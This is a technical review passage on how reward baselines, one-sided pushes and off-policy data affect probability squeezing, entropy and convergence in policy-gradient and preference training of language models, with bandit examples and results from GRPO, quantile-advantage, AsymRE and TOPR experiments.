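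Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, studied squeezing under sharpness-aware minimization, which computes each gradient at a point slightly displaced from the current weights. They predicted from their analysis that the usual displacement would worsen squeezing from downward pushes, while the reverse displacement would reduce it. Both effects appeared in a three-class example. They then trained GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, matching the direction of the displacement to the direction of the push. The preferred answers gained probability, the rejected ones lost it more slowly, and the models' most confident responses stopped gaining it.

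Results from image captioning are harder to interpret. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reduced the weight on rejected captions that the model already considered unlikely. On the COCO captioning benchmark, its 72-billion-parameter model scored 142.6 on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions, against 136.9 for ordinary DPO. But the paper also changed the supervised stage before preference training, and the higher entropy it reported came from that stage, so we can't credit the gain to less squeezing alone.

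### Tests under reinforcement learning

The case for squeezing is much less clear when the policy samples its own outputs. Two papers draw opposite conclusions from the same derivative. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) emphasizes that the most likely alternatives gain the most probability, and attributes a collapse in variety to downward pushes. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) starts from the same proportional gains but treats downward pushes as a way to return probability to plausible alternatives.

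Both can be right, depending on which token is pushed down. A policy mostly samples its most likely tokens, so many downward pushes lower the probability of the most likely token and flatten the distribution. Pushing down unlikely tokens causes the strongest squeeze, but these tokens are rarely sampled from the policy and appear more often in a stored dataset.

Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Sampled Token*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B on mathematics problems with ordinary GRPO, with only upward pushes on correct answers, and with only downward pushes on wrong answers. Throughout training they recorded the average log-probability of the most likely token, the second most likely, and so on. Under ordinary GRPO, the sampled token was increasingly often the top-ranked one. Using only upward pushes sped this up, and using only downward pushes slowed it but did not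 stop it.

They also measured how often a model solved a problem in one attempt and in at least one of 256 attempts. The second figure is lower if the model keeps writing the same answer. Both figures are percentages averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen, 1 attempt | Qwen, 256 attempts | Llama, 1 attempt | Llama, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 76.4 | 14.2 | 68.9 |
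| GRPO | 41.7 | 76.1 | 23.3 | 69.5 |
| Upward pushes only | 39.5 | 72.5 | 20.6 | 67.8 |
| Downward pushes only | 39.5 | 80.3 | 22.5 | 69.7 |

Downward pushes preserved variety better than upward ones, clearly on Qwen and slightly on Llama. So squeezing can't be the main reason these runs lost variety, although it may explain why some concentration remained when all the pushes were downward. But relying mostly on downward pushes can reduce accuracy. After training with a method that gives downward pushes extra weight, Qwen2.5-7B solved 0.8 per cent of a set of logic puzzles in one attempt, compared with 3.1 per cent before training and 34.0 per cent after GRPO.

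*SPS* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the limits of GRPO to squeezing, with more confidence than its main results justify. It reports the share of problems solved within 128 attempts, averaged over five competition benchmarks. Training with GRPO on 3,000 questions lowered this average from 40.0 to 36.7 per cent for a 1.5-billion-parameter model but raised it from 34.7 to 48.0 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter one. The paper suggests that the smaller model started with a more peaked distribution, which would fit the theory, but pass rates alone can't confirm that it did.

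Peng and colleagues say that upward pushes concentrate the policy because it samples its top token most often and so reinforces it most often. That can't be the whole explanation, because an equal upward push on every sampled token would act as a constant baseline and change nothing on average. In their simplest form, one of the two one-sided schemes gives rewards of +1 and 0 and the other gives 0 and −1, so they differ only by a constant baseline of 1. Clipping and length weighting aside, their average updates on fresh samples should be identical, yet the two Qwen models finished nearly 8 points apart at 256 attempts.

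## Can the baseline change the final model when outputs are freshly sampled?

Clipping may explain part of the gap between the two Qwen models that Peng and colleagues trained with one-sided rewards. But a baseline can also change the outcome without clipping, because each training step applies a sampled update rather than the average one, and the updated policy then generates the next sample.

Suppose a policy writes answer A 90 per cent of the time and answer B 10 per cent, and both have the same reward. The answers have separate logits, and the step size is 1. A baseline one point below the reward gives every sampled answer an advantage of +1, and a baseline one point above it gives −1.

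| Advantage of every answer | If the policy writes A (9 times in 10) | If it writes B (1 time in 10) | Average change in the logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | A rises to 91.7% | A falls to 59.8% | 0 |
| −1 | A falls to 88.0% | A rises to 98.2% | 0 |

With the low baseline, the usual step raises the policy's probability of A, and a rare large step the other way keeps the average at zero. Each step towards A also makes the correcting step less likely to be sampled. With the high baseline, the usual step moves the policy back towards an even split. The two rows have the same average and variance, but a run of typical samples moves the policy in opposite directions.

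### Committal and non-committal baselines

Chung and colleagues call the first pattern committal behaviour and the second non-committal. They studied it in bandit problems, where a policy chooses among a few actions, or arms, and each arm pays a reward. Most of their experiments used natural policy gradient, which rescales the gradient according to how strongly each parameter affects the policy's probabilities. With separate logits, this amounts to dividing each push by the probability of the sampled arm:

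$$\Delta z_y = \alpha\,\frac{r(y)-b}{\pi(y)}$$

The other logits do not change. A baseline still shifts all the logits equally on average, so it cancels, but drawing a rare arm now causes a very large step.

Their main example has three arms with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The policy starts with probabilities of 0.6, 11.9 and 87.6 per cent, so it strongly favours the worst arm. At each step they computed the minimum-variance baseline $b^*$, then trained with $b^* - 0.5$ and $b^* + 0.5$, which give gradient estimates of equal variance. With the lower baseline, the policies quickly put almost all their probability on one arm, and in some of the 15 runs that was the arm worth 0.7. With the higher baseline, every run reached the best arm. Some runs with $b^*$ also ended on the wrong arm. Using the average reward as the baseline always led to the best arm, but slowly. When the policy started with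 equal probabilities, $b^*$ and the average reward both did very well, while the lower baseline still failed in some runs.

A two-armed version with rewards of 1 and 0 shows how a run gets stuck. Let $p$ be the probability of the better arm and $\theta$ its logit. A draw of the better arm changes $\theta$ by $\alpha(1-b)/p$, and a draw of the worse arm changes it by $\alpha b/(1-p)$. If $b$ is negative, each draw of the worse arm lowers $\theta$, which makes that arm more likely to be drawn again.

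With $b = -1$, a step size of 0.5 and a starting probability of 27 per cent for the better arm, that probability falls to 16, 9, 6, 3 and then 2 per cent if the policy keeps drawing the worse arm. Multiplying the chances of missing the better arm on every draw, without end, shows that about 48 per cent of runs would never try it. Chung and colleagues ran 100 trials of 200 steps with this baseline at each of three step sizes. The share of trials that ended on the worse arm rose with step size, from 5 to 14 to 22 per cent.

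Any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 solves the two-armed problem, because both possible changes to $\theta$ are then positive. Chung and colleagues also proved that baselines with equal variance aren't always equally safe here. With a baseline more than 1 below $b^*$, the policy can settle permanently on the worse arm. With a baseline at least 1 above $b^*$, they could prove only that $\theta$ eventually passes any given level, which doesn't rule out a later fall.

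The result is stronger with three arms, where the minimum-variance baseline can lead to the wrong arm with positive probability, while a noisier baseline reaches the best arm with certainty. Suppose training has brought the policy to 10, 89 and 1 per cent on the arms worth 1, 0.7 and 0. Under natural policy gradient, $b^*$ weights each reward by one over its arm's probability, so the rare, worthless arm gets most of the weight and $b^*$ is only about 0.10. The middle arm then has an advantage of +0.60, and the 89 per cent of draws that land on it make it more likely. With the average reward of 0.72 as the baseline, those draws would make it slightly less likely. The noisier baseline in the theorem lies between the two best rewards, say at 0.85. Only the best arm then has a positive advantage, so every draw makes the best arm more likely.

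These results suggest judging a baseline by which outputs score above it, as well as by how much noise it removes. But a higher baseline isn't always better. Chung and colleagues trained a policy to cross a grid of four rooms, with small prizes nearby and the best prize in the farthest room. Under natural policy gradient, low baselines made the policy settle early, and the lowest left it unable to reach any prize. With higher baselines, the policy earned more but never quite became optimal. With the plain gradient and perturbations scaled to the size of the advantages, higher baselines again kept the policy more varied, but it earned less.

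### Why the average reward works

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei, Chung and colleagues, 2022) shows that subtracting the average reward can change which action natural policy gradient settles on. Without a baseline, the policy can settle permanently on a worse action. With the average reward $V$ as the baseline, it converges to the best action with probability 1, and the expected shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is the number of steps. Lower variance can't explain the difference. For each action $a$, the variance contains the term $r(a)^2/\pi(a)$ without a baseline and $(r(a)-V)^2/\pi(a)$ with it. Both grow without limit as the policy nears certainty, because some $\pi(a)$ must then approach zero.

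Their explanation concerns how fast a policy commits when it keeps drawing the same mediocre action:

1. Without a baseline, each draw adds about the same amount to the action's logit. The logit grows in proportion to $t$, and the probability left for all other actions shrinks exponentially.
2. Chances that shrink exponentially have a finite sum, as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1. The policy may then never draw anything else, so it never finds out that a better action exists.
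3. With the average reward as baseline, the push fades as the policy commits. If the action pays 0.7 and the others pay nothing, its advantage is 0.07 when the policy is 90 per cent sure of it and 0.007 at 99 per cent.
4. The logit now grows only like $\log t$, and the probability left for other actions shrinks no faster than $1/t$. The sum of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on has no limit, so the policy is certain to draw something else eventually.
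5. As the policy draws better actions and they gain probability, the average reward rises above the mediocre action's reward, and further draws of that action push it down.

Mei, Chung and colleagues call this reducing the aggressiveness of the updates. A decline of $1/t$ is the borderline, and the policy can stop exploring if the decline is appreciably faster.

The guarantee has practical limits. It assumes that the baseline is the policy's true average reward, which a trainer can only estimate, and with noisy rewards the step size has to shrink during training. Reaching the guaranteed result can also take a long time. In a simulation with 20 actions, the policy started with 88 per cent probability on an action with a reward of 0.95, while the best action had a reward of 0.97. The policy took about 8 million steps to move away from the worse action.

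### Plain policy gradient and the size of the step

Language models choose among far more than three actions, and their developers rarely use natural policy gradient. Plain policy gradient is much safer. In *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023) proved that it converges to the best action at rate $1/t$ without a baseline, provided the step size is small enough. The plain update scales the change in a sampled action's logit by $1-\pi(a)$, so when an action has a probability of 99 per cent, sampling it again moves its logit by only a hundredth of the reward. This slows the policy's commitment to an action even without a baseline. Adding one only improves the constants in the theorem.

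*Small steps no more* (2025) removed the condition on the step size, proving that any constant step size eventually leads to the best action. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extended the result to policies whose logits are linear functions of shared features, provided those features meet certain conditions. So in these settings, the baseline can't change where plain policy gradient ends up, given unlimited time.

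Real training runs stop much sooner. *Small steps no more* includes a test with four arms and ten runs of a million steps at each step size. With step sizes of 1 and 10, every run converged. With a step size of 100, one run was still stuck on a worse arm, and with 1,000, three were. Chung and colleagues also tried the plain gradient on their three arms, starting with a probability of almost 49 per cent on each of the two worse ones. By the end, some runs with the low baseline and a few with the minimum-variance baseline still hadn't found the best arm.

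A baseline can also slow learning. In a ten-armed test by Mei, Zhong and colleagues, the best arm started with a probability of 2 or 3 per cent, and subtracting the average of past rewards did worse than using no baseline. Their explanation is that the baseline ends up near the reward of the arm the policy usually draws, so drawing the best arm raises its probability only slightly. That can't be the full explanation, because removing the baseline also makes the updates from the usual arm larger and leaves the average update unchanged. The difference probably comes from the noisier updates without a baseline, which can occasionally move a policy away from a worse arm it favours.

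In *Zero Collapse*, Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026) found that step size can matter more than the baseline. They trained small neural networks to bid in a simulated auction, with five rounds per episode and three runs per setting. The rival always bid 5 and losing bids cost nothing, so a policy that bid below 5 in every round scored exactly zero. Without a baseline, a zero score contributes nothing to the update, so if a step moves most bids below 5, training loses the signal it needs to recover. Some runs improved at first and then stayed near zero.

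A learned baseline gives losing episodes a negative advantage as long as the policy still wins sometimes. With a smooth output function, the baseline prevented most sudden drops in reward at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ but didn't prevent failure at $10^{-4}$. With a less smooth output function, runs failed at every fixed learning rate tested, with or without a baseline. When Kumar and colleagues capped the size of each step instead, all the REINFORCE runs with that function kept a high reward, with or without a baseline. Large steps were the main problem here, and the baseline helped only in a limited range of settings.

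### Advantages and entropy in language models

Nobody can list every answer a language model might give and check whether it has settled on the best one. Researchers track its entropy instead, which measures how spread out the probabilities are:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and a 99-to-1 choice has 0.06. Entropy collapse means the model has become nearly certain of each token, and entropy explosion means it has become nearly random. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) found that performance fell in both cases and was best when entropy stayed within a stable range. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.)

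Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, derived a link between advantage and entropy that holds for small steps without clipping:

$$\Delta H \;\propto\; -A \times \big(\log \pi(y \mid x) - \text{threshold}\big)$$

For a single token, the threshold is the average log-probability of the alternatives, weighted by how much probability each one gains or loses. Raising the probability of a token above this threshold lowers entropy, because the probability comes from alternatives that are less likely on average. Lowering that token's probability raises entropy. Both effects reverse for a token below the threshold, so pushing down an unlikely token lowers entropy, which is consistent with the squeezing effect.

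They measured both sides of the condition while training Qwen3-4B-Base with upward pushes only, with GRPO, and with downward pushes only. In all three cases, the sampled answers were above the threshold on average. They also found why GRPO loses entropy even though its advantages average zero. The model was consistently more confident in answers with positive advantages, so the upward pushes removed more entropy than the downward pushes restored. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) likewise reports that the token-by-token changes under GRPO added up to a loss of entropy until it levelled off.

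Some of this loss occurs with any baseline. The convergence theorems assume that no two actions have the same average reward, but every correct answer to a mathematics problem scores 1. Mei, Zhong and colleagues point out that the average update then favours whichever tied action is already more probable. If two correct answers have probabilities of 40 and 20 per cent and everything else is wrong, one step of size 1 multiplies the ratio between them by about 1.08, and repeated steps leave one correct answer dominant.

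*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports the most severe entropy collapse when training used only tokens with advantages of zero or more, and high entropy when it used only tokens with advantages of zero or less. But dropping tokens by the sign of their advantage is a bigger change than moving a baseline. Adding a constant to every advantage has no first-order effect on average entropy, because rare answers below the threshold offset the common ones above it. As with answers A and B, the offset comes in a few large steps. A short run may never sample the rare answers that produce these steps, and clipping may shrink them.

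One result in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* suggests that the sign of a push isn't enough to predict its effect on entropy. Under GRPO, entropy rose throughout training when downward pushes stopped once a token had lost 10 per cent of its probability, but fell towards zero when losses of 20 per cent or more were allowed. Fewer downward pushes usually mean less entropy, but here they meant more. This may be because the extra pushes mostly hit unlikely tokens, whose probabilities change by large factors more easily.

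Entropy doesn't measure quality either. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO. With one update per batch, the model had an entropy of 0.118 and an average score of 44.1 on five mathematics benchmarks. With two updates per batch, its entropy was only 0.023 and its score was 44.8.

Li, Wang and colleagues used their analysis to design a method that sets entropy directly. It discards answers with positive advantages when entropy is below a target, and answers with negative advantages when entropy is above it. The best target schedule started high and fell linearly to a slightly lower level. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way outperformed an 8-billion-parameter baseline model, and training kept improving for up to four times longer before levelling off.

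### Replacing the mean with a quantile

The most direct test of the baseline on a language model comes from Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantile Advantage Estimation*. They replaced the group mean with a quantile, the value below which a chosen fraction $K$ of the rewards fall. When rewards are only 0 or 1, the quantile can only be 0 or 1 too:

$$b_K = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the share of correct answers is at most } 1-K \\ 1 & \text{if it is higher} \end{cases}$$

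In the paper's main setting, $K = 0.4$, the baseline switches from 0 to 1 at 60 per cent correct. If one answer in four is correct, the baseline is 0, so training makes the correct answer more likely and gives no weight to the three wrong ones. If three in four are correct, the baseline is 1, so training gives no weight to the correct answers and makes the wrong one less likely. Before division by the standard deviation, the net weight is +1 in the first case and −1 in the second, whereas a group-mean baseline gives zero in both. About 80 per cent of answers received an advantage of exactly zero.

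When Qwen3-8B-Base was trained under DAPO with the mean as baseline, entropy surged early, mostly because of answers with negative advantages, and accuracy levelled off after about 100 steps. Replacing the mean with the $K$-quantile suppressed the surge, and accuracy kept rising. Setting $K$ to 0.2 kept entropy low and training stable but gave limited gains, while setting it to 0.8 raised entropy, lengthened the answers and made training erratic.

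Wu and colleagues tested the change in four training recipes. Clip-Higher is DAPO's looser limit on increases in token probability, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov limit updates to the tokens that reduce entropy most, and GSPO clips whole answers instead of individual tokens. The table shows the percentage of attempts that were correct, with 32 attempts per problem on three mathematics competitions.

| Recipe and model | AIME 2024, mean | AIME 2024, quantile | AIME 2025, mean | AIME 2025, quantile | AMC 2023, mean | AMC 2023, quantile |
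|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip-Higher, Qwen3-8B | 39.7 | 48.2 | 32.7 | 34.9 | 92.1 | 93.0 |
| Clip-Cov, Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 46.0 | 33.0 | 37.4 | 87.4 | 90.2 |
| KL-Cov, Qwen3-8B | 44.9 | 44.7 | 33.3 | 33.4 | 86.0 | 88.0 |
| GSPO, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 43.8 | 47.5 | 31.2 | 32.5 | 90.0 | 89.4 |

The quantile baseline did better in ten of the twelve comparisons, though several gaps are small. In the run with the largest gain, 8.5 points, the chance of solving a problem within 16 attempts rose only from 71.2 to 71.6 per cent, so the model mostly became more reliable on problems it could already solve.

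Further tests showed that the right correction depends on whether entropy is rising or falling. When the limit on probability increases was loose, entropy risked exploding, and ignoring wrong answers to hard problems gave nearly the full benefit. Ignoring correct answers to easy problems mattered more when the limit was tight and entropy risked collapsing.

The experiments are more convincing than the theory behind them. Wu and colleagues' proof that a higher baseline always increases entropy after a small step omits the side effect of the net weight, which on average cancels the baseline's effect when samples are fresh. The gains more likely come from the spread of individual updates, from clipping, or from using each batch for several updates, as DAPO does. In a small group, the quantile also depends on the reward it is compared with, which adds some bias.

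### Should the pushing ever stop?

Some alignment researchers trace the problem to the update equation itself. Policy gradient can keep reinforcing an output for the same reward, so even a slightly better output can end up with nearly all the probability. They propose subtracting an estimate of the sampled output's own reward from the reward it receives. Once the estimate is accurate, the advantage is zero and the updates stop. Suppose estimates start at zero and become exact after one visit, and each update adds the advantage to the sampled output's logit. Each logit then rises by its output's reward in total. A policy that starts with equal probabilities for two outputs with rewards of 1 and 0 would stop at 73 and 27 per cent.

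This baseline depends on the output, so the proof that baselines leave the average update unchanged doesn't cover it, and it changes the training objective. Training converges to the starting policy with each probability multiplied by $e^{r}$ and rescaled to sum to one. This policy also maximizes reward under a KL penalty with $\beta = 1$. Without such a penalty, a policy that becomes certain of the best output is correctly maximizing expected reward, so developers who want to keep several good answers have to include variety in the objective.

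## What does the baseline do when the training outputs come from another model?

The proof that a baseline leaves the average update unchanged assumes that the policy being trained generated the outputs. If an older copy or a different model generated them, the baseline becomes part of the objective. Changing the baseline then changes the policy that training moves toward, and more data doesn't remove the difference.

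### Towards the behaviour policy or away from it

Suppose a behaviour policy $\mu$ wrote the outputs, and the trainer applies the plain REINFORCE update to them without importance ratios. Output $i$ turns up in the data with probability $\mu(i)$, so its average weight is $\mu(i)(r(i)-b)$. These weights add up to $V_\mu - b$, where $V_\mu$ is the behaviour policy's mean reward. By the net-weight identity, the average change in each logit is

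$$\Delta z_i = \alpha\big[\mu(i)\,(r(i)-b) - (V_\mu-b)\,\pi(i)\big]$$

On average, the baseline adds $\alpha\,b\,[\pi(i)-\mu(i)]$ to the logit of output $i$ at each step. This term is zero while the two policies agree, so the baseline has no average effect on the first step after sampling. Once the policy has moved, a positive baseline raises the logits of outputs that are now more likely than under the behaviour policy and lowers the logits of those that are less likely. This pushes the two policies further apart, while a negative baseline pulls them back together. For example, if training has raised an output's probability from 10 to 20 per cent, a baseline of 0.5 adds an average of 0.05 to its logit at the next step of size 1, and a baseline of −0.5 subtracts 0.05.

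Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, wrote the same effect as a loss that the update minimizes:

$$\mathcal{L} = C + R^+\,\text{KL}(\mu^+\,\|\,\pi) - R^-\,\text{KL}(\mu^-\,\|\,\pi) - b\,\text{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)$$

Here $\text{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)$ is the average of $\log(\mu/\pi)$ over the behaviour policy's outputs. The distribution $\mu^+$ keeps only the outputs with positive rewards and weights each by its reward, and $\mu^-$ does the same for negative rewards. $R^+$ and $R^-$ measure how much positive and negative reward the data contain, and $C$ doesn't depend on the policy. Training therefore moves the policy towards the outputs with positive rewards and away from those with negative rewards. The last term also moves the policy towards the whole behaviour policy if $b$ is negative and away from it if $b$ is positive.

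The pull can reduce $\text{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)$ only to zero, but the push can increase it without limit, because the divergence keeps growing as the policy's probability for any output in the data approaches zero. Cutting that probability from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent lowers its logarithm by 4.6, and so does cutting it from 0.01 per cent to 0.0001 per cent, even though the policy already almost never writes the output. These further cuts damage a language model, because to produce ever more extreme logits it has to keep changing weights that it also uses for other outputs.

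Le Roux and colleagues conclude that training is guaranteed to be stable only if the baseline is no higher than the lowest reward, so that no output has a negative weight. If rewards are +1 and −1, this means a baseline of −1, which gives wrong answers a weight of zero, so the model learns nothing from them.

### Where training ends up

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) give a less strict limit in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*. They studied the same update, which they call AsymRE, assuming a separate logit for every output, exact average updates and a small enough step size. They proved that the policy converges, and that the result depends on whether the baseline is below the behaviour policy's mean reward.

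If $b < V_\mu$, training always ends at the same policy, wherever it starts:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\max\big(0,\;\mu(y)(r(y)-b)-\tau\big)}{V_\mu-b}$$

$\tau$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula follows from the logit equation, because the policy stops changing when the logits of all surviving outputs rise at the same speed, $\tau$. If an output's average weight is $\tau$ or less, its logit can't rise that fast, and its probability goes to zero.

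If $b = V_\mu$, the policy ends up putting all its probability on the output with the largest $\mu(y)(r(y)-b)$, which is its frequency in the data times its advantage. Outputs that tie for the largest value share the probability. The policy can therefore favor a common, fairly good output over a rare, excellent one. If $b > V_\mu$, the final policy depends on the starting policy but almost always puts all its probability on a single output.

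The behavior changes at the mean because of the term $-(V_\mu-b)\,\pi(i)$ in the logit equation. With a baseline below the mean, this term slows the growth of an output's logit more as the output becomes more probable, so several outputs can coexist. At the mean, the term vanishes, and nothing stops the output with the largest weight from dominating. Above the mean, the term changes sign and raises an output's logit more as the output becomes more probable.

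Arnal and colleagues also analysed repeated rounds, in which the trainer runs the update to its limit, copies the resulting policy into the behaviour policy and starts again. With a fixed baseline below the initial mean reward, the mean reward never falls from one round to the next. Whether the rounds lead to the best output depends on a second, lower threshold for the baseline, because an output that disappears in one round can't come back later.

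### An example with three outputs

Suppose the behaviour policy produces three outputs with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and their rewards are 1, 0.8 and 0. The mean reward is $0.1 + 0.48 = 0.58$. The policy being trained starts as a copy of the behaviour policy.

With a baseline of 0, the average weights are 0.10, 0.48 and 0. They already add up to $V_\mu - b = 0.58$, so $\tau = 0$, and dividing by 0.58 gives probabilities of about 0.17, 0.83 and 0. Each later round multiplies the ratio of the best output's probability to the middle one's by $1/0.8 = 1.25$, so the best output's probability approaches 1.

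With a baseline of 0.4, the weights are 0.06, 0.24 and −0.12, and $V_\mu - b$ is 0.18. If the first two outputs both keep some probability, then $0.06 + 0.24 - 2\tau = 0.18$, so $\tau = 0.06$. That equals the weight of the best output, so the best output gets probability zero and the middle output gets probability one.

| Baseline | Average weights (best, middle, worst) | Probabilities after one round | Rounds until the best output leads |
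|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +0.20, +1.08, +0.30 | 12.7%, 68.4%, 19.0% | 18 |
| 0 | +0.10, +0.48, 0 | 17.2%, 82.8%, 0% | 9 |
| 0.3 | +0.07, +0.30, −0.09 | 8.9%, 91.1%, 0% | 8 |
| 0.4 | +0.06, +0.24, −0.12 | 0%, 100%, 0% | never |
| 0.58 (mean) | +0.042, +0.132, −0.174 | 0%, 100%, 0% | never |
| 0.9 | +0.01, −0.06, −0.27 | 0%, 100%, 0% | never |

A very low baseline is safe but slow because it keeps the policy close to the behaviour policy. With a baseline of 0.3, the best output becomes less likely relative to the middle one in the first round, then gains on it by a factor of 1.4 in each later round and still comes out ahead sooner than with a baseline of 0. A baseline of 0.4 eliminates the best output.

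The last row shows that an output with a negative weight can still gain probability. At a baseline of 0.9, only the best output has a positive weight, and every sample of the middle output lowers that output's probability. The middle output still ends up with all the probability because the net weight is −0.32, and a negative net weight raises the logits of probable outputs most.

Training takes many steps to reach the limits in the table. At a baseline of 0.4, which is the exact borderline, the best output's probability shrinks roughly like $2.8/t$ after $t$ steps of size 1, so it is still about 0.3 per cent after 1,000 steps. A trainer that refreshed the behaviour policy before then would keep some chance of sampling that output. With less stale data, the baseline can therefore be higher before training loses good outputs.

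Arnal and colleagues ran a larger version with 100 outputs, random rewards between 0 and 1, and a behaviour policy with a mean reward of 0.54. The number of surviving outputs shrank gradually as the baseline rose, then dropped to one when the baseline reached the mean. Among baselines below the mean, higher ones tended to earn more reward in a single round. But over 40 rounds of 500 steps each, baselines of 0.525 and 0.54 led to worse final policies than baselines of 0.5 or less. With baselines at or above the mean, the policy got stuck at once.

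### Llama collapses at the mean

The same team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH, a set of 12,500 high-school problems, with rewards of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. A copy of the model, refreshed every 250 training steps, generated eight answers to each prompt. The baseline was the average reward of the eight answers plus a fixed shift between −0.5 and +0.3. The team used no importance ratios or KL penalty.

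With negative shifts, training stayed stable, and accuracy on the training problems tended to rise as the shift approached zero. Test accuracy followed the same trend more weakly. With a shift of zero, accuracy collapsed near the end of the run, and larger shifts made it collapse sooner. Arnal and colleagues then repeated the comparison at the threshold. All seven runs with the baseline at the group mean collapsed, while all seven with a baseline 0.1 lower stayed stable. Results were similar with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

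The contrast is striking because the two baselines are so close. If rewards are 1 and −1 and half the answers to a prompt are correct, lowering the baseline by 0.1 changes the weight on a correct answer from 1 to 1.1 and on a wrong one from −1 to −0.9. With rewards of 1 and 0, the equivalent change in the baseline would be 0.05.

The theorem predicts where the threshold is better than what happens there. With two-valued rewards and a baseline at the mean, only correct answers have positive weights, so each prompt's policy should settle on its most common correct answer. Training accuracy should then approach 100 per cent, but in the experiment it collapsed. Arnal and colleagues attribute the collapse to lost diversity, which a model needs when one set of weights must answer thousands of different prompts. Consistent with this, entropy fell faster with higher baselines. But runaway logits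 on wrong answers could also have damaged the shared weights, and the runs don't distinguish between the two explanations.

They also don't show that a margin of 0.1 is always safe. In the three-output example, a baseline 0.1 below the mean would be 0.48, which still eliminates the best output if the round runs to its limit. Arnal and colleagues say that the baseline should be lower when the data are staler.

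### Why low baselines are safer here

When samples are drawn from the current policy, a low baseline is the risky choice because it encourages committal behaviour, in which the policy keeps reinforcing whatever it happens to draw. Each time an output is reinforced, it becomes more likely to be drawn and reinforced again. A fixed behaviour policy prevents this feedback because an output's share of the data stays the same however probable the policy makes it. If all the weights are positive, the policy converges to the behaviour policy reweighted by reward, and every output keeps some probability.

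High baselines are also no longer safe, for the same reason. The updates that lower an output's probability no longer fade as the output becomes unlikely, because it keeps appearing in the stored data.

This would explain why Marek and Ryabinin found that rewards of +1 and 0 were the only stable choice when the copy of the model that generated the answers stayed frozen, but the least stable when they kept refreshing it. Most large training systems fall between these two cases, since they refresh that copy every few updates.

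### Fading out the wrong answers

A low baseline isn't the only way to stop the endless push. Le Roux and colleagues designed an update, TOPR, that weakens each downward push as the output becomes less likely. It multiplies the usual REINFORCE step by

$$w(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the reward is positive or zero} \\ \min\big(1,\ \pi(y)/\mu(y)\big) & \text{if it is negative} \end{cases}$$

where the reward is the one left after subtracting any baseline. A wrong answer that has become ten times less likely since sampling gets a tenth of the original push. The average weight on such an answer is proportional to $\mu(y) \times \pi(y)/\mu(y) = \pi(y)$, as it would be with fresh samples. Correct answers keep their full weight even if the policy has become unlikely to write them, so training can recover a good answer that it has accidentally suppressed.

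Le Roux and colleagues proved that the resulting objective has an upper limit, and that it would have no upper limit if the multiplier on negatively rewarded outputs leveled off at any value above zero.

The TOPR experiments used Llama 3 8B and GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 7,473 training questions, then trained on them in one pass, with rewards of +1 and −1, no baseline and no KL penalty. With plain REINFORCE, performance improved at first and then collapsed, until most of the model's answers lacked a recognizable final result. PPO stalled because most answers soon moved outside the range in which its clipping allows updates. DPO did better and TOPR did best. Training on correct answers alone was stable but produced a clearly less accurate model than TOPR did, so wrong answers are worth keeping if the trainer can control their effect.

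#### How much weight should correct answers get?

With rewards of +1 and −1, a baseline $b$ between those values gives a correct answer a weight of $1-b$ and a wrong one a weight of $-(1+b)$. If a fraction $p$ of the answers are correct, their share of the total weight, ignoring signs, is

$$\tilde p = \frac{p\,(1-b)}{p\,(1-b)+(1-p)(1+b)}$$

Le Roux and colleagues call this the effective proportion of positive examples. It makes changing the baseline comparable to changing the mix of right and wrong answers in the dataset. A baseline of −1 gives an effective proportion of 100 per cent, because wrong answers then have zero weight.

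The mean reward is $p - (1-p) = 2p-1$. Using it as the baseline makes $1-b = 2(1-p)$ and $1+b = 2p$, so

$$\tilde p = \frac{2p(1-p)}{2p(1-p)+2p(1-p)} = \frac12$$

For two-valued rewards, the mean baseline therefore gives correct answers exactly half the weight, however many there are. The exception is when all the answers are correct or all are wrong, which makes every weight zero. In Arnal and colleagues' stable runs, correct answers got slightly more than half, about 55 per cent for a prompt with half its answers correct.

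Le Roux and colleagues tested TOPR on two GSM8K datasets of 50,000 answers, one with 10 per cent correct and one with 50 per cent. They varied the baseline to move the effective proportion of correct answers from 1 to 100 per cent. Test accuracy peaked at an effective proportion of about 10 to 20 per cent on both datasets, and fell markedly above 50 per cent. The optimum on MATH was similar. On the half-correct GSM8K dataset, an effective proportion of 10 to 20 per cent corresponds to a baseline between 0.6 and 0.8, above the mean reward of 0. Arnal and colleagues, using the same reward scale, saw training collapse with a baseline at the mean.

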